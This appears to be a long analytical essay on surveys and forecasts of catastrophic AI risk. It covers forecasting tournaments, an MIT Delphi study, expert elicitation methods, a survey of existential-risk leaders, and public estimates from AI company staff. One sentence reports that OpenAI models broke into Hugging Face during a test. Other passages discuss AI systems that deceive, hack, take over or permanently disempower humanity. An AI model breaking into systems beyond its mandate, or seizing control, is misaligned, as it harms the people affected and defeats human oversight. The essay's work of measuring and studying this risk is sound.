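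The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also uses quartiles to describe how panelists differ from one another, for instance in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Readers therefore have to check whether a 25th percentile is the value that a typical expert thinks the outcome has a 25% chance of falling at or below, or the value that a quarter of the experts' best estimates fall below. Questions about what other panelists will say can cause similar confusion. In the comments on FRI's *Introducing LEAP*, a reader noticed that FRI had misreported one such question, and FRI corrected it.

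The latest answers on AI catastrophe come from the ninth round, which FRI ran between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The outcome is the same as in the 2022 tournament, the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians under two assumptions about progress by 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Insider.gr, a Greek news site relaying a Bloomberg article, gives the medians without either assumption:

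| Median estimate of AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, no assumption | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

Insider.gr says that assuming rapid progress roughly doubled the estimates, while the Forecasting Research Institute says that it raised them about fivefold. Both claims fit the experts' figures for 2100, because their estimate assuming rapid progress was 10%, which is twice their estimate with no assumption about the pace of progress and five times their estimate assuming slow progress.

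Each panelist gives only one probability of catastrophe for each date and scenario, with no interval, but the scenarios provide some of the missing information. A panelist who gives 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress expects to revise her estimate by 2030, like Ben in the first section, while one who gives 5% for both does not. FRI could publish the typical difference between each person's two answers, which the separate medians above don't give. It already calculates the share of all catastrophic risk that each person attributes to AI and then takes the median, which was 67% for experts if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow.

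Between 2022 and 2026, the AI experts' median probability of a catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 12% to 5%, while the superforecasters' median went from 2.13% to 2.4%. The experts' median was 5.6 times the superforecasters' in 2022 and only about twice as high in 2026. A change in who was surveyed is a more likely explanation than AI experts becoming much less worried over those four years. The 2026 panel includes economists and policy staff, whereas the 2022 figure came from about 30 people working on AI. The 2026 panel answered before OpenAI revealed in July that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, so these figures don't include any reaction to that.

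Superforecasters gave a median probability of 70% that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% among experts and 35% among the public. But they are less worried than the experts that such events will grow into something that kills hundreds of millions.

### How much a short-run record should count

The argument for giving superforecasters more weight is that they have shown they can forecast, which an AI researcher who is good at building AI systems may not have done. Many safety researchers also chose their work because they fear AI, which isn't true of superforecasters. Superforecasters may be less prone to groupthink on the subject too. But they earned their record on questions unlike those about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most of the evidence comes from geopolitical questions about the next two years.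 In one well-known forecasting competition, questions stayed open for an average of 214 days. Tetlock has found that experts forecasting 25 years ahead can beat simple extrapolation on some kinds of question, but they are much less accurate than when forecasting two years ahead or less.

The tournament has since produced a track record on more relevant questions. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, covering AI progress, weapons and energy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups, for instance, underestimated how soon AI systems would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.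 This happened in July 2025, five years earlier than the experts had forecast and ten years earlier than the superforecasters had.

Equal accuracy removes most of the reason to prefer superforecasters on AI, but it doesn't make the experts' 3% more credible than the superforecasters' 0.38%. Neither group has much of a track record with probabilities this small. To test which estimate is better, we would need about a hundred similar, independent questions. On average, fewer than one of the events would happen if the probability were 0.38%, and three would happen if it were 3%. Human extinction by 2100 is only one question, and no one could score the forecasts if it happened.

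Humanity's survival of AI until 2100 would be only weak evidence for the superforecasters' view. Their median probability of survival is 99.62% and the experts' is 97%, so survival would shift the odds in the superforecasters' favour by a factor of only 1.03. Most of the questions in the follow-up resolve by 2030 and will show which group understood the next few years better. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much that should count in judging forecasts for the rest of the century.

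## A Delphi study of 272 experts on the severity of AI harms

Researchers at the RAND Corporation devised the Delphi method in the 1950s. The experts in a Delphi study never meet, whereas participants in the forecasting tournament argued with one another directly. The organiser sends each expert a questionnaire, then sends back the group's answers and reasons with the names removed. The experts may revise their answers, and the organiser repeats this for several rounds. This way, experts can learn from one another without deferring to whoever is most senior or talks most.

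*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare 24 kinds of AI risk, from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. The organisers, from MIT FutureTech, the MIT AI Risk Initiative and the University of Queensland, ran three rounds between September and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

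Experts needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI risk or governance to qualify. The organisers invited 826 people from their own database and colleagues' nominations, and 163 (20%) took part. The other 109 presumably came through professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Only nine participants said they worked at a frontier AI company. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts.

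Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 163 people were eligible to rate the lack of transparency in AI systems, but only 34 were eligible to rate environmental harm. Someone who has spent years on AI-enabled weapons may be unusually worried about them, so ratings of two risks may differ partly because different people rated them.

### One hundred points over five levels of harm

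For each risk, the organisers asked "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" by 2030, and experts divided 100 points among five levels. They did this once for "business as usual", in which nobody takes additional measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts. The levels cover ten areas of harm, three of which are shown here:

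| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
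| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse |

According to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, experts were to rate a risk that could cause several types of harm at the highest level that applied. A risk therefore counts as catastrophic if it reaches the top level in any of the ten areas.

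One expert, asked about unfair discrimination by AI under business as usual, gave a 70% probability to substantial harm (level 3) and 30% to severe harm (level 4). The expected severity is (0.7 × 3) + (0.3 × 4) = 3.3. The variance is only 0.21, because the expert was sure the harm would be at least substantial and divided the probability between two neighbouring levels.

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* has an invented answer that we can use as a second expert: 20% negligible, 30% minor, 30% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic. The expected severity is 2.55 and the variance is about 1.25, because this respondent has little idea how bad the harm will be. For the two together, the variance identity gives:

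- average individual variance: (0.21 + 1.25) / 2 = 0.73
- disagreement: each mean is 0.375 from the pooled mean of 2.925, and 0.375² = 0.14
- pooled variance: 0.73 + 0.14 = 0.87

About 84% of the pooled variance comes from each expert's own uncertainty about how bad the harm will be, and 16% comes from disagreement between them. If each had given only a single best guess, the first expert would probably have said "substantial" and the second either "minor" or "substantial", and nobody could have calculated either share from those answers.

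This calculation treats the five levels as equally far apart. For financial losses, this is roughly right on a logarithmic scale, because the upper limit of most levels is 100 times the lower limit. The assumption is worse at the top level, where a disaster that kills two million people gets the same score as human extinction. Two experts who both assign a 20% probability to catastrophic harm could disagree widely about the probability of extinction, and their answers would look identical.

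### How much experts disagreed about dangerous capabilities

The experts gave "dangerous capabilities" the highest average probability of catastrophe, at 21.5% under business as usual (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). This risk covers AI systems with abilities such as deception, hacking or designing weapons, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or an accident.

That interval measures the precision of the average, but we can also use it to estimate how much the experts disagreed. It implies a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. If all 120 experts who claimed knowledge of this risk answered, their individual probabilities had a standard deviation of about 2.4 × √120 ≈ 26 points. If a fifth of them dropped out, it was about 24 points. The pooled variance is 0.215 × 0.785 ≈ 0.17, so disagreement makes up between 33% and 42% of it. That is close to the 39% for AI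 researchers on extinction in 2023, although the Delphi experts had seen each other's answers and reasons.

A standard deviation larger than the mean also indicates that the answers were skewed, with many low probabilities and a few very high ones. Saeri and colleagues publish means, which is a defensible way to pool a panel's probabilities. But the median, which better reflects a typical panelist's view, was probably well below the mean of 21.5%.

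### What an 18-out-of-24 headline contains

Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These are the five with the highest expected severity:

| Risk | Experts who claimed knowledge | Catastrophic, business as usual | 95% interval for the mean | Catastrophic, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
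| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Dangerous capabilities, weapons and competitive dynamics (an AI race that leads developers to release unsafe systems) all have an expected severity of 3.49. But their probabilities of catastrophe differ by up to 5 percentage points, so experts must have put more of the probability for competitive dynamics in the middle of the scale.

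The 10% threshold has no special status, and Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across it. The interval for false information already extends below 10%.

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the top result as a 20% chance that, within five years, AI will acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do enough damage to kill millions of people. But the experts' 21% estimate also covers a $100 billion loss in which nobody dies, and many of them seem to have been thinking of financial losses. In their comments, some experts divided $100 billion by five and treated $20 billion a year as the threshold. One wrote that AI-assisted financial scams already exceed that amount. For that expert, catastrophic harm from fraud is close to certain and will consist of many ordinary thefts.

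Another expert objected that a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year would together lose $100 billion if AI put them out of work for one year. That loss would count as catastrophic on the study's scale, though the expert thought it could easily happen in a future that goes well for humanity. Because the question covers gross losses and does not subtract benefits, an expert in this study could give a high probability of catastrophic harm and still be optimistic.

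Combining the 18 risks into one probability that something catastrophic will happen would also be a mistake, because the experts did not estimate the joint probability. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the probability of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%. If they were as strongly correlated as possible, it could be as low as the highest single estimate, 21.5%. The risks also overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

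In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and AI experts both gave median probabilities below 0.4% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. Most of the gap between those figures and 21.5% could come from comparing a median with a mean and from different definitions, since the tournament's definition required about 800 million deaths. The use of five boxes may also contribute. People asked to spread probability over a list of options tend to start from equal shares, here 20% each, and adjust too little. An expert with no strong views who started there and halved the share in the top box would report a 10% chance of catastrophe. The organisers could test for this effect by splitting the top box in two for a random half of the panel, for instance at 100 million deaths. If the two new boxes together received much more than the single box did in the other half, the probabilities would partly reflect the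 number of boxes.

### What experts thought mitigations would achieve

Under pragmatic mitigations, expected severity fell for all 24 risks, by 0.36 to 0.53 levels. Each level corresponds to about a factor of 100 in monetary loss, so the median fall of 0.44 levels is roughly an eightfold reduction in the typical loss. The probability of catastrophe fell by 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, 9 for weapons and 8 for AI misalignment. It stayed above 5% for every risk and above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation.

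Saeri and colleagues point out that the risks with the highest probabilities had the most room to fall. Comparing proportional falls partly corrects for this. The probability for competitive dynamics fell by more than half, while those for dangerous capabilities and weapons fell by a little over two-fifths. Experts therefore seem to have seen competitive dynamics as the easiest of these risks to reduce, perhaps because, as one of them argued, developers could set up a mutual insurance company and police each other through it.

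The same people answered both questions, so the difference between each expert's answers shows how much that person thinks depends on policy. This is more informative than two separate averages. However, the organisers kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short to avoid anchoring experts on a particular budget or law, so one person may have imagined voluntary guidelines and another mandatory safety tests. An expert who saw both questions together would also have felt some pressure to give a lower answer to the second. One panelist noticed that their estimates had shifted by about 5 points and wondered how much of the shift came from a preference for round numbers.

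### Learning, conformity and people who leave

Saeri and colleagues do not report how much the spread of answers changed between rounds, but they have released the data, so others could calculate it. Their example of the feedback on severity comes from the third round, so experts may have had only one chance to revise their severity answers. The feedback consisted of charts of the group's answers, the comments, and an AI-written summary of the comments. There were 12 comments on misalignment, which 125 experts claimed to know about.

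If the answers did converge, the experts may have learned from each other or merely conformed. An expert on competitive dynamics wrote that they had raised their scores after reading the comments, because they now thought that many severe harms could be traced back to developers cutting corners. This looks like learning, since the expert names the argument that changed their mind. But a person who moves towards the middle of a chart without giving a reason may simply not want to stand out. Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant tested for this in a Delphi study around 1970 by giving participants a false group rating for an item they had at first rated low. Its ratings then rose to well above average, so the anonymity that protects participants from a dominant colleague apparently doesn't stop them from conforming to a group rating.

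An organiser could separate the two explanations by randomly showing some experts only the reasons and others only the numbers. If those who saw only the numbers revised their answers just as much, conformity would be the better explanation. Public data can support a weaker test, which checks whether experts who revised their answers also wrote down why.

Some panelists resisted the group. One thought every organisation in the AI industry was highly vulnerable to false information, and wrote that this "may not be consensus" but they stood by it. Others still disagreed about what to count. For example, doctors estimate kidney function with statistical formulas, some of which give results that are too high for certain patients, who then miss out on transplants and die. An expert asked whether to count all those deaths, or to compare them with the deaths that would occur if doctors used an expensive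 blood test that the same patients' insurance might not cover. Such differences increase the measured disagreement, even between people who expect the same future. A Delphi study is supposed to reveal them so that the organiser can settle them before the next round.

The organisers did define consensus for another set of questions, which asked who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for it, on scales from 1 to 5. At least 90% of answers had to be within one point of the median and more than 60% exactly on it. Where the median was 5, 81% of the vulnerability ratings met this standard, compared with 14% where it was 3. Experts may well agree more about extreme cases, but a median of 5 also makes the standard easier to meet. It requires about half the panel to have answered exactly 5, which nearly satisfies the second condition, whereas a median of 3 can come from answers scattered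 across the whole scale. The organisers applied no such test to severity, where they say experts differed most over the probability of catastrophe.

Drop-out can look like convergence even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 40 experts in a panel of 100 give 5%, another 40 give 20%, and 20 give 60%. The mean is 22% and the standard deviation is 20 points. If the 20 who gave 60% leave because they are tired of being in the minority, the mean falls to 12.5% and the standard deviation to 7.5 points. In the MIT study, 58 people (21%) did not complete all three rounds, about the same proportion as in this example, though nothing indicates that they held unusual views. Comparing rounds using only the people who answered in both avoids this problem.

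In the later rounds, experts found their earlier answers already entered, so someone who clicked through without thinking looks the same as someone who read every comment and kept their answers. Pre-filling saves busy people a lot of work, but it means that unchanged answers in this study would be poor evidence of settled opinion.

### SHELF, IDEA and Cooke's method

Delphi is one of several structured methods for questioning experts. Three others are widely used in fields such as engineering, ecology and public health, and each could be applied to AI risk.

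**SHELF**, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, is for a small group, often four to eight people, with a trained facilitator. It works best for estimating a quantity, such as the first year in which AI can do every job.

1. The experts read a shared file of evidence and practise on an unrelated question.
2. Each privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, then a median, then the two quartiles. The limits come first because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it.
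3. The facilitator fits a curve to each person's numbers and shows all the curves side by side. Experts explain why theirs differ.
4. The group agrees on one distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after listening to the whole discussion.

In the last step, people describe a reasonable outsider's view, so nobody has to give up their own opinion, but the result is a single curve. If half the group expects human-level AI around 2028 and half around 2052, they may settle on a broad hump in the middle, when none of them expects it. An organiser who wants to measure disagreement should publish the private curves from the second step.

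**IDEA** stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", and it can be run by email or video call. For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best estimate, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. The experts then see the anonymous answers, discuss them with a facilitator, and privately make second estimates, which don't have to agree.

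Because experts choose their own confidence levels, the analyst first rescales their intervals to a common level. Suppose an expert's best estimate of the losses from AI-enabled fraud in 2030 is $40 billion, with limits of $20 billion and $100 billion and a confidence of 60%. To get an 80% interval, the analyst multiplies each limit's distance from the best estimate by 80/60. The lower limit becomes 40 − (20 × 1.33) ≈ $13 billion and the upper limit becomes 40 + (60 × 1.33) ≈ $120 billion. The analyst then averages the best estimates and the adjusted limits across the group. For the probability of a yes-or-no event, IDEA omits the confidence level and asks only for a lowest, highest and best probability. That interval has the ambiguity described in the first section, unless the organiser says what evidence could change the estimate.

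**Cooke's method**, named after the mathematician Roger Cooke, weights experts by their performance instead of seeking agreement. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for the quantities of interest and for about ten test questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or soon will. If an expert is well calibrated, about one true answer in ten should fall outside the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The analyst calculates an accuracy score, which is how probable the expert's record would be if the expert were well calibrated. With one miss in ten, this score can be about 0.68. With six misses, three on each side, it is about 0.002. A second score rewards narrow distributions, so that experts can't do well by giving very wide ones. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts below a chosen accuracy threshold get no weight.

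| Method | What each expert supplies | How the group answer is made | What happens to individual distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT's Delphi study | Points over five levels of harm | Equal-weight average | Kept, and data released |
| SHELF | Limits, median and quartiles | Agreement with a facilitator | Recorded before the discussion, then replaced by one curve |
| IDEA | Lowest, highest and best estimates, plus confidence | Usually an equal-weight average | Kept from both rounds |
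| Cooke's method | Three percentiles | Average weighted by test scores | Kept, including those with zero weight |

Cooke's method has the strongest claim to accuracy where good test questions exist. For AI, these could be about benchmark scores or spending on data centres over the next year. Skill at answering them may not carry over to forecasting catastrophe by 2100, and this is as uncertain as it is for the superforecasters' record. The method also often gives one or two experts most of the weight, which removes disagreement from the result, sometimes nearly all of it.

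### Experts' intervals are usually too narrow

The test questions in Cooke's method measure how well experts judge their own uncertainty, and most experts have done poorly on them. Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke reviewed 33 studies with 320 experts and found that about seven in ten had an accuracy score below 0.05. A score that low means that if the expert's percentiles had been right, results that bad would have occurred less than one time in twenty.

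Earlier experiments found the same in people without special expertise. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students factual questions and had them give ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true answers. About 43% of the true answers fell outside their ranges, instead of 2%. After the students saw their results and tried again, 23% still did.

The wording of the question can reduce overconfidence somewhat. In 2010, Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested IDEA's four-step question on epidemiologists and ecologists. After adjustment to a common confidence level of 80%, the experts' intervals contained the truth 68% of the time. The experts were still overconfident, but less so than when the researchers set the confidence level in advance.

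MIT's panelists supplied no intervals, but the expert who put 70% on substantial harm and 30% on severe harm gave the other three levels no probability. If many did something similar, the study understates individual uncertainty and overstates disagreement's share of the total. For example, suppose experts' mean estimates for the arrival of human-level AI have a standard deviation of 6 years, and each expert also states a distribution with a standard deviation of 6 years. Disagreement is then 36 / (36 + 36), or half of the pooled variance. If a realistic standard deviation for each expert were 12 years, disagreement would be 36 / (36 + 144), or a fifth.

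## What AI safety leaders and AI company staff said in 2026

Only nine of the 272 Delphi experts said they worked at a frontier AI company, and the Delphi organisers did not aim to recruit leaders of AI safety organisations. Both groups have more influence than most experts because they decide what the field works on and what the companies release. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security asked attendees for their estimates. The summit is a small, invitation-only event that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the existential risk field.

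The organisers asked, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" They published the answers of the 59 people who consented. The mean was 34.1% and the median 25%, with a standard deviation of 24.2 percentage points. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Answers in the twenties were the most common, but nine people gave 70% or more. If those nine averaged 80%, the other fifty would have averaged about 26%, and the nine would have raised the mean by about 8 points.

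The standard deviation is almost the same as the 23 points among AI researchers in 2023, but nobody in the summit data went below 5%, while at least half of the AI researchers gave 5% or less. The pooled variance is 0.341 × 0.659 ≈ 0.225, of which disagreement contributes 0.242² ≈ 0.059, or 26%, compared with 39% for the AI researchers. Summit attendees therefore disagreed less than the AI researchers did, relative to the maximum possible given each group's average.

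The question did not mention AI, so the 25% also includes anything else that could go permanently wrong by 2100, though most attendees probably had AI in mind. One respondent thought full extinction would be hard to cause, and expected most of the danger to come from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

### What counts as disempowerment

Several respondents explained their different interpretations of "permanent human disempowerment". One did not count futures in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if no humans like us were around. Another counted only futures in which humanity loses control and few or none of its values survive, and excluded a deliberate handover to a successor species. A third put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and thought disempowerment might not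 make the future bad. A fourth wondered how much control most people have over their lives today.

Suppose two attendees both give 8% to extinction, 12% to AI systems that take over and discard human values, 20% to a peaceful handover to successors who keep those values, and 60% to humans staying in charge. The first doesn't count the handover as disempowerment and answers 20%. The second does and answers 40%. If everyone held these beliefs, but half the group counted the handover and half didn't, the standard deviation would be 10 points even though nobody disagreed about the future. The resulting variance would be about a sixth of the variance in the real answers (10² against 24.2²).

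The true share could be larger or smaller, because most respondents didn't say which reading they used. The organisers could find out by asking people to divide 100% among the four outcomes. This would also help measure optimism, since someone who answers 40% because they expect a happy handover is more hopeful than someone who answers 20% and means extinction.

### Two dates from each respondent

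The organisers also asked for the year by which AGI would be 50% likely and, optionally, the year by which it would be 25% likely. They defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone used it for that.

| | Respondents | Median | Mean | Middle half | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of 25% probability | 48 | 2030 | 2030.0 | 2028–2031 | 2026–2040 |
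| Year of 50% probability | 59 | 2033 | 2034.3 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |

The gap between one person's two dates measures that person's uncertainty. Someone who answers 2030 and 2033 sees a one-in-four chance that AGI will arrive between those dates. Someone who answers 2032 and 2033 has the same median but is much surer that AGI won't come early. The two means differ by 4.3 years, which is also the average gap if the 11 people who skipped the optional question were typical.

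These two dates don't measure the later half of the distribution. The respondent who gave 2030 and 2033 would reach 90% confidence in AGI's arrival by about 2039 if her beliefs follow a symmetrical bell curve, but not until about 2046 if they follow a curve with a long right tail (a lognormal curve starting in 2026). If everyone were as uncertain as she is, disagreement would account for about two-fifths of the group's pooled variance under the first assumption and about a fifth under the second. A third question, asking for the year of 75% or 90% probability, would have largely settled which assumption is closer.

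People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment, but the correlation was only −0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. Dates may matter more than this suggests, because half of the attendees put the 50% date for AGI within the same five years, and such a narrow range can weaken a correlation.

### One person's range and many people's medians

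In the comments on the published results, a reader argued that the survey understates the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. He cited two forecasters from AI Futures, the group known for the scenario *AI 2027*. In January, Daniel Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles for the arrival of artificial superintelligence were 2027 and 2195, and Eli Lifland's were 2028 and 2165.

Another commenter replied that this was a different kind of distribution. In the terms of the variance identity, Kokotajlo's 168 years describe one person's uncertainty, whereas the summit's range of 2027 to 2045 describes disagreement among many people's medians.

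The two can't be compared, because either can be large when the other is zero. If 59 survey respondents all held exactly Kokotajlo's beliefs, each would have a range of 168 years, but their medians would be identical, so the spread of medians would be zero. If each were instead completely certain of some year between 2027 and 2045, their medians could spread over 18 years with each person's range at zero.

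The first commenter accepted the correction and made a fairer comparison, using the spread of median dates for both groups. Among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, the middle half of the median dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to some time after 2120. At the summit, the middle half ran from 2031 to 2036. The groups and the definitions still differ. One reader attributed the summit's narrower spread to the definition, since automating 90% of jobs is a more practical standard than automating all of them. The first commenter thought the main reason was that the surveys covered different people.

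He is probably right about the dates, though the wording could matter too, since answers to AI Impacts' two questions about automation differ by decades. One summit respondent estimated that leaving out physical jobs would bring their dates forward by one to three years. A shift of that size is too small to reduce a spread of more than 75 years to one of five.

### Whom the organisers invited

The sharpest criticism of the survey came from a commenter who said that the organisers had chosen guests partly because they agreed with a particular cluster of ideas, sent them memos by some of its central figures, polled them, and then described the results as what leaders in AI safety think. He guessed that the cluster represents about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. He was most worried about the questions on priorities, where 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for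 preventing people from using AI to seize power. Several widely read memos had argued for this increase.

The organiser replied that the description of the guests was fair for an event about existential risk, and that some people had answered the survey after reading the memos. But he said that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, that many respondents had thought about these questions long before, and that many probably answered before the full agenda came out. Running the survey gave him the impression that leaders in the field hold a wide range of views.

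This answers the complaint about memos better than the one about invitations. Another commenter listed five groups he thought fell outside the cluster, including MIRI, the Pause AI movement, academic machine-learning researchers and people at Anthropic. An attendee thought that about half of them were decently represented. The critic proposed a stricter test of whether the organisers invited the few people in each group who disagree most with the consensus.

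Of the missing groups, more guests from MIRI would raise the mean estimate and more academics would lower it. Adding both could leave the median near 25% but make the spread much wider, so the guest list may distort the measured disagreement more than the central estimate.

The level of the estimates also depends on who is invited. In AI Impacts' survey from December 2024, 51% of researchers gave 10% or more and 26% gave 25% or more. If an organiser had invited only those who gave at least 10%, about half of them (26 out of 51) would have given 25% or more, so their median would have been about 25%, the same as at the summit. The two surveys asked different questions, and a few summit guests gave less than 10%. Still, inviting people who already take the risk seriously would be enough to produce the difference between the two groups' medians, 10% and 25%, so that difference need not mean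 that safety leaders know something other researchers don't.

The dates have the same problem. Another commenter pointed out that people who think AGI is far away have less reason to make a career of AI safety, and that those who worry mainly about present-day harms tend to call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend such a summit.

### Few surveys of company staff

No anonymous survey of catastrophe estimates among staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI appears to be public. The closest equivalent is the answers of the six OpenAI employees surveyed in 2021. *Conjecture internal survey* reports the answers of 23 people at Conjecture, a much smaller AI safety start-up, in April 2023. They answered two of AI Impacts' questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment. Their median estimate was 70% for a catastrophe due to loss of control and 80% for one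 due to AI in general. Among the AI researchers surveyed later that year, the medians were 10% and 5%, respectively.

Conjecture's staff gave the broader event the higher probability, as logic requires, probably because they could compare the two questions. The AI researchers, who each saw only one version, did not. A few lower answers pulled the staff's means below the medians, to 59% for loss of control and 71% for AI in general.

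A commenter advised readers not to revise their views based on the numbers. He recalled that Conjecture's founder put the probability of doom at around 90% and had set up the company on the assumption that very little time was left. Such a company attracts people who agree, so its staff would probably give high estimates whether or not AI was dangerous. He added that the same answers from Facebook's AI staff would be much stronger evidence. If he is right, an outsider can't learn much about the risk from these estimates, though they could still be correct.

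The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit, runs an anonymous survey of staff at six of the largest AI developers. AIWI asks them what concerns they have, what stops them from speaking up and how their companies handle complaints, but not how likely they think a catastrophe is.

### The statements of September 2026

In place of a survey, the public has had a series of statements. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Several of his former colleagues agreed with him in public, and the non-profit Palisade Research then published interviews with other current and former staff. These are some of the estimates that resulted:

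| Person | Position | How likely | What and by when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Leads alignment science at Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within ten years |
| Neel Nanda | Research scientist at Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction |
| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction |
| Samuel Marks | Leads scalable oversight at Anthropic | "Could" happen | Extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years |
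| Paul Christiano | OpenAI board member | "Meaningful risk" | Irreversible loss of control in the very near term |
| Jacob Coxon | Formerly at OpenAI and Anthropic | "A strong chance" | The end of humanity in the near term, if development does not slow soon |

TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes Hubinger and Marks. Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* quotes Christiano. Coxon's estimate comes from a BBC interview described in The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). Nanda called his own figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

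These statements can't be used to calculate a median. Hubinger's "over 10%" is a lower limit, so his estimate might be 11% or 60%. Recording it as 10% would probably understate his estimate and could exaggerate his agreement with Nanda. Christiano gave separate percentages for several outcomes in 2023 but no number this time, and "meaningful risk" has no agreed numerical meaning. Coxon's "strong chance" is conditional on development not slowing down, so his unconditional estimate could be much lower.

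The numbers aren't independent either. In the same week that Hubinger posted his figure, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", adding that nobody knows how to estimate it. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* lists this and Hubinger's figure among several numbers. Hinton may have been asked about Hubinger's 10%. If so, he was agreeing that a colleague's number was reasonable, which is weaker than arriving at it himself, and readers who count the two as separate estimates will overestimate how much the experts agree.

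Anthropic declined to comment on the posts. In an August risk assessment, it had said the risk of catastrophic harm from highly capable AI doing its own research was low, though it was less confident of this than before. That assessment is compatible with Hubinger's view. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he also considers the risk from current models low, but worries about a future superintelligence that emerges when AI systems improve themselves.

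### More fear in private?

Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he hears "the same people express fear privately". If so, public estimates from AI companies are too low. Messages that the New York Times saw give his claim some support. In *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*, Isaac and Conger report that one Anthropic employee wrote, "It's what we've all been saying", and another wrote that Coxon had made the group chat public. But people join group chats with colleagues who share their concerns, and "we" in such a chat may be a small part of the company.

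Coxon, who worked at both companies, thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes well but many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized" them. His best-known sentence, that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, does not mention this difference.

In *Existential risk from AI survey results*, Bensinger lists a similar effect as one possible explanation for why his anonymous respondents in 2021 were so worried. Publicizing estimates and attaching names to them may select for lower ones.

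Marks wrote that, in general, more senior employees are more concerned, though he can only report what his colleagues tell him. Coxon's claim could explain part of this if senior staff feel safer speaking frankly to one another. Senior people may also know more about the systems, or may have joined when few people without strong views about AI risk wanted such a job. A survey that recorded seniority and year of joining could start to separate these explanations.

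### Who speaks, who stays and who profits

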